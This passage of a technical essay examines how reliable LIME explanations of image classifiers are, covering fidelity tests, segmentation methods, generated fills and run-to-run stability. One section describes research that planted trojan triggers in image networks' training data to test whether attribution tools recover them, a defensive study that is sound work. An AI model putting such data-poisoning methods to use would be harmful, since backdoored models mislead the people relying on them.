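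They tested this on 1,000 images for each network, comparing the five regions with the largest positive weights under each method. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 if the lists contain the same regions, and about 0.05 if one is a random choice from 60 regions. For a network with one hidden layer, trained to only 35% accuracy on small images, the index was 0.99. It was 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same images. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, the most complex network they tested.

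An index of 0.35 means the two lists typically share two or three of their five regions. That's well above chance, and Garreau and Mardaoui add that even where the regions differ, they tend to lie close together. But the weights were quite different, and the agreement was weakest on the kind of network people usually want explained. Agreement also depends on the model's output changing smoothly. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and integrated gradients would be zero for every region whatever LIME found.

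Agreement between the two methods wouldn't prove either right in any case, since here they used the same regions and the same fill.

### What the picture leaves out

LIME's default image leaves out the sizes of the weights and all the negative weights, as in the guitar example. A region outside the highlights may therefore have had no effect, or it may have been the strongest evidence against the class.

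A figure in a paper that shows only the highlighted regions doesn't show how well the surrogate matched the classifier either. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a linear surrogate might match badly if the classifier was highly non-linear near the image. They noted that LIME can estimate the match from the samples it already has and show the estimate to the user.

The paper that introduced LIME describes a case that no weighting of regions can explain: a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no single region contains it. If LIME hides a region under its mean colour, the patch stays sepia, and all the weights should be near zero. With a grey fill, hiding a region would remove a little of the tone, so the weights would be small and spread over the whole image. In either case, the default software would still highlight the five regions with the largest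 positive weights, however small. The user would see, say, a hat or a lamp post and might well find it a plausible reason for "retro".

Readers who see an explanation for only one class also can't tell whether other classes would produce the same picture. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. These were attention maps, not LIME explanations, but LIME's highlights for two classes can also overlap. Rudin therefore objects to the habit of presenting a method with explanations for the correct class only. She adds that knowing which part of an image a network attends to doesn't reveal what it does with that part.

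### Measuring fidelity

The most direct test of a surrogate is the R-squared used above, with each squared error multiplied by its sample weight:

R² = 1 − Σ π(f − g)² / Σ π(f − f̄)²

where π is the sample weight, f the classifier's output, g the surrogate's output and f̄ the weighted mean of the classifier's outputs. It costs nothing extra, since LIME has all the numbers already.

However, LIME usually computes R-squared on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate, which inflates the score. Even if the classifier's outputs were pure noise, a surrogate with 60 regions would get an R-squared of about 0.06 with 1,000 samples, and about 0.4 with the 150 that Xplique takes by default. Using fresh masks would remove this problem, but the test would still cover the half-hidden images that LIME samples, and a surrogate can fit those well and still be wrong about small changes to the photograph.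 A low R-squared shows that a linear surrogate matches the classifier poorly, but not what the classifier does instead, as in the "both" and "either" cases.

Deletion and insertion tests check the weights against the classifier directly, without using the surrogate's fit. In a deletion test, the researcher hides the regions one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, and records the class probability after each step. A fast drop suggests that the explanation put the important regions first. An insertion test starts with every region hidden and uncovers them in the same order, so a fast rise suggests the same thing.

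These tests can distinguish the two wolf classifiers. Under deletion, the outputs are 1, 0, 0 for the classifier that needs both regions and 1, 1, 0 for the one that needs either. Under insertion, they are 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1. But if a researcher uses the tests to grade the explanations, the first classifier's explanation does well on deletion and badly on insertion, and the second's does the opposite, even though LIME ranked the regions equally well for both. Such scores are useful for comparing several methods on one classifier and one image, but less useful for judging whether an explanation is good in absolute terms. They also rely on partly hidden images, as LIME does, and a test that uses LIME's own fill will tend to favour LIME.

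A stricter approach is to use a model whose important features the researcher already knows. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regression models and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, restricting them so that no prediction used more than ten words. They then checked how many of those words appeared in LIME's explanation. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

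That is a good result, but it doesn't transfer easily to photographs. The words LIME switched on and off were the features the models used, but an image classifier doesn't use superpixels as features. LIME also had 15,000 samples per explanation, 15 times the image software's default. Finally, the result was measured by recall, which doesn't penalise irrelevant words. If a model used four words in a review, a list of ten that included all four would score 100%, even though the other six were irrelevant.

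### Planted triggers

For images, researchers can create known features by tampering with the training data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to respond to planted triggers, called trojans. They pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. After training, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog, and a clownfish made it choose albatross. A green star caused a wallet to be classified as an orangutan, and a strawberry caused a red wolf to be classified as a goose. The four triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test images, so there was little doubt about what had caused the errors.

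Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods, including LIME, on 100 images containing the triggers, using two networks. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the trigger's true position. For comparison, they included a simple edge detector, which marks outlines and uses no information from either network.

LIME beat the edge detector modestly on average. Only occlusion, one of the oldest methods, beat the edge detector consistently. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output. Occlusion had an advantage because each trigger was a single compact patch, and Casper and colleagues note that it is known to do poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. Overall, they saw "few signs of success" among the attribution methods.

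This is the most relevant test of LIME here because it used images and a known cause. However, the score penalizes LIME heavily for highlighting extra area around the trigger. A trigger covered about 8% of the image. If a map highlighted exactly one region, which contained the whole trigger but was twice its size, the correlation would be only about 0.67, although a person would spot the smiley face at once. Casper and colleagues also used the ready-made version of LIME from the Captum library, so the result applies to that version and its settings. But they made the task easier by giving every method images that already contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have.

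The benchmark also had triggers that Casper and colleagues didn't use to test the attribution methods. Four were styles, such as the texture of wood grain or elephant skin, applied to the whole photograph. As in the sepia case, no region contains the cause. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which followed the benchmark, reports that various tools had by then helped people discover all the patch triggers and all those based on natural objects, but that style triggers remained hard to find.

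*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) combines planted triggers with deletion. It scores a map by whether changing the marked pixels lowers the probability of the planted class and restores that of the correct class. Methods based on gradients and integrated gradients did best in its comparison, but they need access to the network's internals, so they can't replace LIME when a user can only submit images and see the outputs.

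### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

Rudin's main objection, which doesn't depend on any of these scores, is that "explanations must be wrong," because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. She thinks this undermines trust in the explanations, and therefore in the model. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly.

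She also argues that a surrogate can agree with the model almost perfectly and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a nonzero coefficient, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

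This second argument has less force against LIME for images. ProPublica's model was fitted to data on real defendants, whose characteristics were correlated. LIME creates its own samples by hiding each region independently, so snow and wolves aren't correlated in them even if they were in the training photographs. But two things in the same superpixel always appear and disappear together, so LIME can't separate their effects.

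Some philosophers reject Rudin's standard because scientists learn a lot from models that are false in known ways. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law is simple and close to the truth over a wide range of conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. LIME's surrogate could likewise be a deliberate simplification that drops minor influences so that a person can grasp the main one. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) similarly argues that fidelity has to be balanced against comprehensibility and that simplified models can lead indirectly to objective understanding.

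I think this reply defeats the claim that an imperfect surrogate can't explain anything. It does much less to defend the typical LIME picture. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at high pressure, and can check. Someone looking at a highlighted photograph without an R-squared can't tell how well the surrogate fits the classifier. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) accepts the comparison with scientific models but criticizes researchers in explainable AI for mostly avoiding testing their approximations or establishing where they hold, and warns that local models may give false assurance.

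In the default image software, LIME's samples typically hide half the photograph, which doesn't fit its supporters' further claim that it concentrates on small changes to the input. The display also greys out regions with negative weights and every region ranked below fifth, so a grey region may still matter to the classifier, though supporters see the grey as a useful signal that it doesn't.

Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations". The term fits LIME almost literally, because a region's weight is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs. If the fit and the sampling are adequate, a weight of 0.5 for the snow reliably shows that it generally helps the "wolf" score, but not whether the classifier would still label this wolf a wolf on grass. To find that out, a user has to hide the snow and run the classifier again.

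## How do the choice of regions and the fill change the explanation?

LIME can give weight only to the regions it starts with. A user can hide the snow only if some of those regions cover the snow and little else. The result also depends on what LIME paints over the snow.

In the earlier wolf example, the classifier adds 0.6 for snow, 0.2 for the head and 0.1 for the body. If the snow and the head share a region, that region gets a weight of 0.8, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that three quarters of it come from the snow. If the snow is instead split into four regions that contribute equally, each gets a weight of 0.15, and the head now has the largest weight of any region, although the classifier is the same. A region can also contain evidence both for and against a class. If one half of a region adds 0.3 and the other half subtracts 0.3, the region's weight is zero.

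### How quickshift draws borders

The software's default method, quickshift, works in two steps, which Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes and analyses. It first calculates a density for every pixel, which is high when many nearby pixels have a similar colour:

density = Σ exp(−(a² + c²) / (2k²))

The sum is over the pixels in a square around the given pixel, where a is the distance in the image to each of them, c is the difference in colour, and k is a scale setting (unrelated to LIME's kernel width). Quickshift then links each pixel to the closest one with a higher density, measuring closeness by both position and colour, and removes any link longer than a set limit. Pixels that are still connected form a region.

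Neither step uses information about objects. A border usually appears where the colour changes sharply. Garreau proved that quickshift very probably separates two flat areas if their colours differ by at least 3k. Nothing guarantees a border when the difference is smaller, so the edge of a white dog may end up in the same region as the snow behind it. Strong contrast inside an object can also split it into several regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) gives zebra stripes as an example.

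Quickshift also divides flat areas arbitrarily, because the density there varies only with random noise in the pixels. In one of Garreau's photographs, the default settings of a popular image library split a fairly uniform area into 56 regions. The number of regions also depends on the size of the image. With the same settings, quickshift produced 87 regions in one photograph and 20 in a copy half as wide and half as high. So explanations of the same photograph at different sizes can have very different levels of detail. Doubling k for the larger version reduced the number to 19, but users have to know to do this.

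Extra borders make the picture untidy and can also keep regions the classifier needs out of the display. If a classifier needs a whole shape that extends over five regions, each region gets a weight of only about 0.06, as in the shape detector described earlier, and may not be displayed.

### Testing other segmentation methods

An experiment on blood cells shows how poor the default can be. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues trained a network to recognise malaria in microscope images of single cells, with 96% accuracy on test images. They took 100 images of infected cells, each with one visible sign of the parasite, and marked the relevant area by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they compared the marked area with the region LIME weighted most, using the Jaccard index, computed here on areas instead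 of lists of regions.

| Segmentation method | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

SLIC and Compact-Watershed let the user control how compact the regions are, while Felzenszwalb's method joins pixels based on the contrast between neighbours and can produce regions of very different sizes. Tuning quickshift raised its score by 0.37, and replacing it with the best method added only another 0.09, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except default quickshift to maximize overlap on this task, so the scores would probably be lower on new images. Values near 0.98 are surprisingly high for a comparison with hand-drawn outlines, and I trust the gap between default and tuned quickshift more than the order of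 the top methods.

A region that fits the parasite neatly is easier to read, but the experiment measured only agreement with people, so its score can't show whether the network used the whole parasite, its dark centre or its edge. Schallner and colleagues warn that Compact-Watershed, which produced small, even regions, might do worse where the important features are large and irregular.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests the explanations against the classifier. The researchers trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared quickshift and SLIC with a plain grid and with boxes drawn around blocks of text by optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads printed text from images. They hid regions by turning them black. The insertion and deletion scores are areas under the probability curves.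 Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Regions | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion. The researchers conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document, but a 4 × 4 grid that ignores the content of the page still beat quickshift and SLIC on R-squared and insertion. The grid was also the most consistent of all the methods when they repeated LIME on the same page. Having few regions therefore seems to help even when the regions don't match the content. Adding a fine grid around the text boxes removed most of their advantage.

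The row with one background region has the highest R-squared in the table, but the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score. That region contains all the blank paper, so hiding it turns everything except the text black. The surrogate can predict that this affects the classifier, but ranking the regions by weight evidently didn't put them in a useful order. Quickshift's low deletion score is weak evidence of a good ranking, because its insertion score is just as low. This suggests that the network gave the class almost no probability on most partly blackened pages, whichever fragments were missing.

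The choice of regions also affected whether people could discover a fault. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes typical of one class, and networks can use them as a shortcut. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents checked. With SLIC, the code was among the five highest regions in only 5 of those 15. LIME's default display of five regions would have left it out in the other ten, where its average rank was about 39.

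The comparison in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* favours text boxes because it includes only documents in which text boxes ranked the code first, which leaves out any in which only SLIC did. The paper's explanation, that SLIC merges the code with the surrounding background and so dilutes its importance, is also incomplete. Splitting the code across several regions would lower its weight, but merging alone shouldn't lower it much, because hiding a merged region still hides the code.

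### Regions drawn by a person

LIMEcraft lets the user control part of the segmentation by outlining an object or uploading an outline. The tool then divides the inside and the outside separately into as many pieces as the user wants, so no piece crosses the outline. Hryniewska and colleagues designed it partly for medical images. In one of their examples, LIME had divided a skin lesion into just two regions and the healthy skin around it into much smaller ones, although a doctor would want the most detail in the lesion.

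The LIMEcraft paper tested how noise affects the explanations from LIMEcraft and LIME, using ten images of handwritten digits and the same clustering method for both tools. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's. The test's design partly explains this, because the user's outline stayed fixed in LIMEcraft while LIME had to find new borders in each noisy image. The paper also had 20 people examine an image classifier with both tools. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, particularly on the borders of the regions, but disagreed about whether they would use it in future. The study measured their opinions and didn't check whether they reached correct conclusions about the classifier.

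LIMEcraft also lets users edit an object's colour, shape or position and run the classifier again. For one mole, the classifier gave the correct class, melanocytic nevus, a probability of 55%. After Hryniewska and colleagues changed the mole's colour, it gave 99.8% to a different class, benign keratosis. Hiding the mole would have shown that the classifier responded to that area, but not that it responded to the colour. (The classifier was right only about 65% of the time, so the example says more about the tool than about skin lesions.)

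The drawback is that a user who overlooks a lesion won't outline it, as Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge. The lesion can still get some weight, because the tool also divides the unmarked area into regions, but those regions may split the lesion or merge it with healthy skin.

### Regions drawn by another model

A model that has learned to outline objects can also produce recognisable regions. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which usually uses Segment Anything as that model. The model outlines everything it finds in the image, and the outlines are often nested, such as a car and its doors. DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree and uses the largest objects as regions. It assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the most important objects into their parts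 and repeats the explanation.

The main test compared explanations of one network's predictions on 100 photographs, with the conventional methods adjusted to produce about as many regions as Segment Anything. The first two result columns in the table give numbers of photographs out of 100, all using the ordinary LIME surrogate. The last column comes from 87 online participants, who rated explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5.

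| Segmentation method | Removing the highlights changed the prediction | The highlights alone preserved it | Share of image highlighted | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 17% | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 15% | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 12% | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 12% | 2.59 |

The biggest gain is in the first column. If the classifier recognises a dog from many parts of its body, removing a few fragments leaves enough to recognise, but removing the whole dog doesn't. Segment Anything also removed about 40% more of the image than quickshift did, which must account for some of the difference, although SLIC removed nearly as much as Segment Anything and did far worse.

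Watershed preserved the prediction slightly more often than Segment Anything. In the deletion test that Knab and colleagues ran, where lower scores are better, plain LIME scored 1.12 with Segment Anything, 0.81 with SLIC and 0.79 with Watershed. With three modified versions of LIME, Segment Anything did better than both, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50. Knab and colleagues also caution that conventional segmentation methods may work better where recognising the important features takes specialist knowledge.

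The ratings are harder to interpret. Participants saw the predicted class and judged how well each explanation fitted their intuition, so they were likely to prefer a complete, neatly outlined guitar to fragments of one. They could not tell whether the network had used the whole guitar. Knab and colleagues accept that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works, so they also ran the other tests. Whole-object regions can also obscure which part of an object the network used, since LIME would highlight the entire guitar even if the network had used only the strings.

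Changing the regions made much more difference than modifying the surrogate. Across the four versions of LIME in this experiment, the number of predictions changed by removing the highlighted regions stayed between 72 and 74 for Segment Anything and between 33 and 35 for quickshift. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, reached a similar conclusion starting from RISE, another method that hides random parts of an image. Segmentation had a significant effect on their results, while the formula for calculating importance had little effect.

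### What takes the place of a hidden region

Even with ideal regions, a fill that resembles the original can leave an important region with a weight near zero, as with the patch of blue sky. Choosing a different colour doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Inpainting Insights* reports a test of eight fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black, the mean colour of the region, of the image and of the neighbouring regions, and the median colour at the edge of the image. LIME didn't rank the plaster first with any of them.

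Shape is one possible reason, because a region painted in a single colour keeps its outline. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much of an object remains after different fills. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole and used a network to classify the result. The network classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

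| What replaced the bird | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even a grey silhouette contains a lot of information about the bird, though some of it may come from the surroundings. Random noise removed the most information, but a bird-shaped patch of noise looks nothing like an ordinary photograph.

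The unnatural appearance of the filled images is also a problem. A network trained on ordinary photographs has never had to classify one covered in grey patches, so its output may fall because of the patches themselves rather than what they hide. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a freight car correctly with a probability of 0.83. That probability fell to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 in a LIME sample that greyed out the background and left the car visible. Either the network depended heavily on the background or the grey itself disrupted the classification, and a surrogate fitted to such samples can't separate the two effects.

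Agarwal and Nguyen found evidence that the grey fill itself often changed the network's answer. Across 100,000 perturbed images made from 200 photographs, about a fifth of the network's top answers were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a fungus with grey, ruffled caps. If the probability of the class being explained is close to zero in nearly every sample, the surrogate has almost nothing to learn from.

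A classifier can behave differently on perturbed images than on real ones, so an explanation built from perturbed images may not reflect how the classifier behaves on real ones.

### Generated fill

An inpainter is a model that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey fill with an inpainter called DeepFill and left the rest of the method unchanged. They compared this version, LIME-G, with grey-filled LIME on 2,000 photographs of objects and 2,000 of scenes.

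Replacing LIME's grey fill with generated content gave small but fairly consistent improvements. When the explanations were used to draw a box around the object, the error rate fell from 28.1% to 26.6%. This test rewards highlighting the object, even if the network used something else. The deletion test is more informative, and its score (lower is better) fell from 0.136 to 0.117 for objects and from 0.192 to 0.158 for scenes. It removes pixels by setting them to zero, which is more like grey fill than generated content, so it should have favoured LIME if anything. On a third test, which crops the image to the most important area and classifies the crop, the two methods were about equal.

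*Inpainting Insights* repeats the idea with a newer inpainter, LaMa, in a method called LILI. The method can fail because Quickshift's regions often miss a thin strip at the border of an object. In one photograph of rose hips, that strip was enough for LaMa to draw the hips again. Expanding each hidden area by eight pixels removed the hips, and the class probability then fell sharply.

The researchers measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network finds in real and altered images. Lower scores mean the images are more alike. LILI scored 6.7, LIME with its mean-colour fill 30.5, and LIME-G 56.5, so by this measure LIME-G's older inpainter produced less realistic images than flat patches of colour. However, a low score doesn't guarantee that an inpainter is useful for LIME, because one that perfectly redrew every hidden object would score very well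 and still be useless for this purpose.

They judged the explanations with the cropping test, on 100 photographs. Its score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the share of the image inside the crop and p the probability of the class when the network sees only the crop, enlarged. Lower is better. LIME averaged −1.63 and LILI −1.82 with an expansion of three pixels. That difference is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller with the same probability. It is a real improvement if it holds up, but the scores varied much more than that between photographs, and the researchers chose the three-pixel setting on the same 100 images. With eight pixels, the amount that had removed the rose hips, LILI averaged −1.69. Generating the fill also raised the time per explanation from about 4 seconds to 12.

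The two studies differ on whether generated fill makes repeated runs more consistent. Agarwal and Nguyen found that it did, while *Inpainting Insights* reports the most consistent results for plain LIME. Different baselines may explain this, since one study compared generated fill with grey and the other with the mean colour of each region. Generated fill also varies in a way that a fixed colour does not, because what the inpainter paints over the snow depends on which other regions are hidden. The snow's weight therefore comes from comparisons with many different replacements.

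### What a generated fill assumes

An inpainter fills gaps with what its training images make likely. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave DeepFill photographs of birds with the background missing, it put feathers and beaks into the background. LIME's random masks hide about half of the regions, so the inpainter often has to make this kind of guess. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and celebrity faces, which prepare it poorly for filling a gap in a chest X-ray. Hospitals would need an inpainter trained on medical images, and would then have to decide whether it should replace a shadow on the lung with healthy tissue or with another shadow.

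Filling hidden regions with an inpainter can also hide a spurious feature. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, and LIME hides the snow but leaves the wolf. If the inpainter has also learned that wolves usually stand in snow, it will paint more snow. The classifier's output won't change, the snow will get a weight near zero, and the user will conclude that the background doesn't matter. A grey fill might have exposed the classifier's reliance on snow, but it could also have lowered the output simply by looking strange.

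I don't think a neutral fill exists. The choice of fill determines what the region is compared with, and realism is only one quality a user may want in a fill. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves should replace the snow with something else, such as grass, even if wolves on grass are rare in the training images.

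## Does LIME give the same explanation twice?

Running LIME twice on the same photograph, with the same regions and fill, can produce two different explanations. LIME draws its masks at random, so each run fits the surrogate to a different set of perturbed images. Stadler and colleagues call this the most frequent criticism of the method. They add that a feature can count in favour of a prediction in one run and against it in the next, depending on the sample size and the kernel width.

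A small change to the image can also change the explanation. The classifier may give a slightly brighter copy of a photograph the same class with nearly the same probability, while LIME highlights different regions. Knab and colleagues list both problems under stability, together with changes in the model. They point out that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell which of these caused it. Taking more samples reduces the differences between runs, but it doesn't make LIME less sensitive to changes in the image.

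### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of agreement between runs is the Jaccard index of their top regions. Garreau and Mardaoui also used it to compare LIME with integrated gradients. With the default display of five regions, the index can take only six values.

| Regions shared, out of five | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 |

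If two otherwise identical top-five lists differ by one region, their Jaccard index is a third lower. Longer lists agree more by chance. With 60 regions, two random lists of five score about 0.05, while two of 20 score about 0.2, so an index of 0.4 is weaker evidence of consistent explanations for top-20 lists than for top-five lists.

The Jaccard index ignores the weights, so if the fifth and sixth regions have nearly equal weights and swap ranks between runs, the index falls even though the explanation has barely changed. Visani and colleagues proposed one index for whether repeated runs select the same features and another for whether the features' coefficients agree, judged by how far their confidence intervals overlap. Swapping the fifth and sixth regions would lower the first index but have little or no effect on the second.

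These comparisons don't work directly for two versions of an image, because quickshift may draw different borders in each. Region 17 of the original then has no counterpart in the copy, so the researcher has to compare the highlighted areas pixel by pixel.

### How large the sampling error is

Regression theory gives the size of the random error in a region weight. It depends on the residuals, the differences between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's. If all samples count equally and LIME hides each region half the time, then

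standard error = 2 × residual spread / √n

where n is the number of samples and the residual spread is the standard deviation of the residuals. The standard error is the typical distance between the weight from one run and the weight LIME would reach with unlimited samples. With 1,000 samples and a residual spread of 0.2, it is 0.4/31.6, or about 0.013. Fitting 60 regions and using the default kernel makes it only about 5% larger.

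An error of 0.013 hardly matters to a region with a weight of 0.3, but it can reverse the order of two regions with true weights of 0.03 and 0.02. If their errors are independent, the difference between their estimated weights has a standard error of about 0.018, nearly twice the true gap. The weaker region then ranks higher in roughly 29% of runs, and two separate runs disagree about the order 41% of the time.

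| Samples | Standard error of a weight | Runs that put the two regions in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 16,000 | 0.003 | 1% |

The error is larger than the formula suggests when the sample is smaller, because the surrogate has few samples per region. With 60 regions and Xplique's default of 150 samples, the standard error is about 0.04, and the order is wrong in about 43% of runs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

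The formula also connects stability to fidelity, because random error comes only from the part of the classifier's output that the linear surrogate fails to reproduce. In the earlier three-region wolf example, the classifier was a plain sum, so the surrogate matched it perfectly and the residuals were zero. Any run with enough different masks would give the same weights, apart from a slight effect of the ridge penalty.

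The weights can also be so small that even a modest error can change the ranking. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, with a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. When they divided it into 50 regions, the probabilities for the perturbed images varied enough for LIME to identify the important regions. With 200 regions, nearly all the probabilities fell within a narrow range and the region weights were small and almost uniform, but LIME would still have highlighted five regions.

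### Pictures that exaggerate the changes

How unstable LIME looks depends partly on the display. Suppose LIME colours every region, green for a positive weight and red for a negative one, and 40 of the 60 regions have no effect on the classifier. The weights of those 40 scatter around zero, so each region is equally likely to be green or red in any run. About 20 regions, a third of the total, will therefore change colour between two runs, while a region with a true weight of 0.1 almost never will.

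Researchers saw this pattern in 2019 with a small network trained to distinguish images of people holding guns from images of people without them. Coloured regions flipped easily from one analysis to the next, which made LIME look unreliable, but the regions that flipped had low weights, and the heavily weighted ones were consistent.

Part of the apparent instability comes from using two colours for a quantity that varies continuously. Shading each region by the size of its weight would make the flips nearly invisible, since a pale green region would turn pale red. The default display leaves out negative regions, so colours can't flip, but it has a similar problem at its cut-off. Regions with weights near the fifth-largest can appear at full strength in one run and be missing from the next.

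This defence of LIME works only for a photograph in which a few regions have large weights and the rest have almost none. In the hyena example with 200 regions, all the weights are small, and better shading would only show that no region stands out.

### What the convergence guarantee promises

The convergence theorem by Garreau and Mardaoui, which leaves out the ridge penalty, promises that all the weights together will be within a distance ε of their limiting values with probability at least 1 − η, provided that n is at least the larger of

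2¹⁵ × d⁴ × e^(2/ν²) × ln(8d/η)

and

2²¹ × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) / ε² × ln(8d/η)

where d is the number of regions, ν is the kernel width and the classifier's output lies between 0 and 1. For 60 regions, the default width of 0.25, a distance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the second expression comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁹ samples. The factor e^(4/ν²) alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Choosing a very wide kernel removes that factor and still leaves about 5 × 10²¹.

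This many samples would guarantee the result, but far fewer may achieve it. The proof has to cover every possible classifier, and it uses a pessimistic bound at each step. For instance, it allows for every sample having as little weight as an image with all its regions hidden, which is 0.0003 at the default width. A typical sample has half its regions hidden and a weight of 0.5. The proof raises the 0.0003 to a high power, which is where e⁶⁴ comes from.

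The theorem establishes that two users with different random masks are estimating the same numbers, and that both get closer to them with more samples. However, it can't be used to judge whether the default of 1,000 samples is enough. The standard error above is much more useful for that, and LIME can calculate it from the residuals of a single run.

Tan and colleagues proved similar guarantees for LIME with their L2 kernel and for GLIME-Binomial, the version of their method that hides fewer regions when the kernel is narrow. LIME's bound contains the factor 2^(8d) and GLIME-Binomial's doesn't, so they conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But each bound gives a sufficient number of samples, which may be more than the method needs, so comparing the bounds doesn't show which method needs fewer. GLIME-Binomial's own bound contains e^(4/σ²), which is again e⁶⁴ at a width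 of 0.25, yet a few hundred samples were enough in their experiments.

### Taking more samples

The simplest remedy is to increase n. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and so about four times as long. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025), in *MindfulLIME*, tried this on 200 chest X-rays, explaining each one ten times. With quickshift regions, going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples raised the average time per explanation from about 12 seconds to 48. The explanations became somewhat more stable but still varied. That fits the calculation above, in which 13% of runs with 4,000 samples still put two closely ranked regions in the wrong order.

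Averaging ten runs of 1,000 samples has almost the same effect as one run of 10,000. The standard error falls to about 0.004, and the chance of getting the wrong order falls to 4%. In the experiment with the gun images, averaging also made the explanations more informative. Unlike one long run, separate runs let the user judge the error without a formula, by seeing how much the results differ.

A user still has to decide how many samples are enough. S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a statistical test to choose the number. As Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar describe it, the test uses the central limit theorem, by which averages of many random samples follow a bell curve, to find how many samples a stable explanation needs. For the two regions with weights of 0.03 and 0.02, LIME needs about 8,700 samples to rank them correctly 95% of the time. With weights of 0.030 and 0.029, it needs about 870,000,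 because the requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the weights are exactly equal, no number is enough, so any such test needs an upper limit on samples.

Tan and colleagues note that S-LIME's stability requires substantially more computing time. Much of that time may go into ranking regions that a reader could treat as tied. Reporting the tie would take less computation, though LIME's display has no way to show one.

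OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, adjusts the kernel width instead. The user sets the fidelity the surrogate must reach, and OptiLIME looks for the width that gives the most stable explanation at that level. Stadler and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, since it requires repeated runs of LIME. Changing the width also changes what the weights mean, because it changes how much each sample counts.

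### Stratified sampling

Another approach is to choose better masks. Rashid and colleagues attribute the poor results with many regions to LIME's sampling. Nearly all the samples are half-hidden images, and the classifier may give the class almost no probability on any of them.

Their method first draws a number q between 0 and 1 for each sample, then keeps each region with probability q. Every number of kept regions becomes equally likely, as in the sampling scheme of the 2016 paper. To avoid changing what LIME estimates, they multiply the weight of each sample by a correction,

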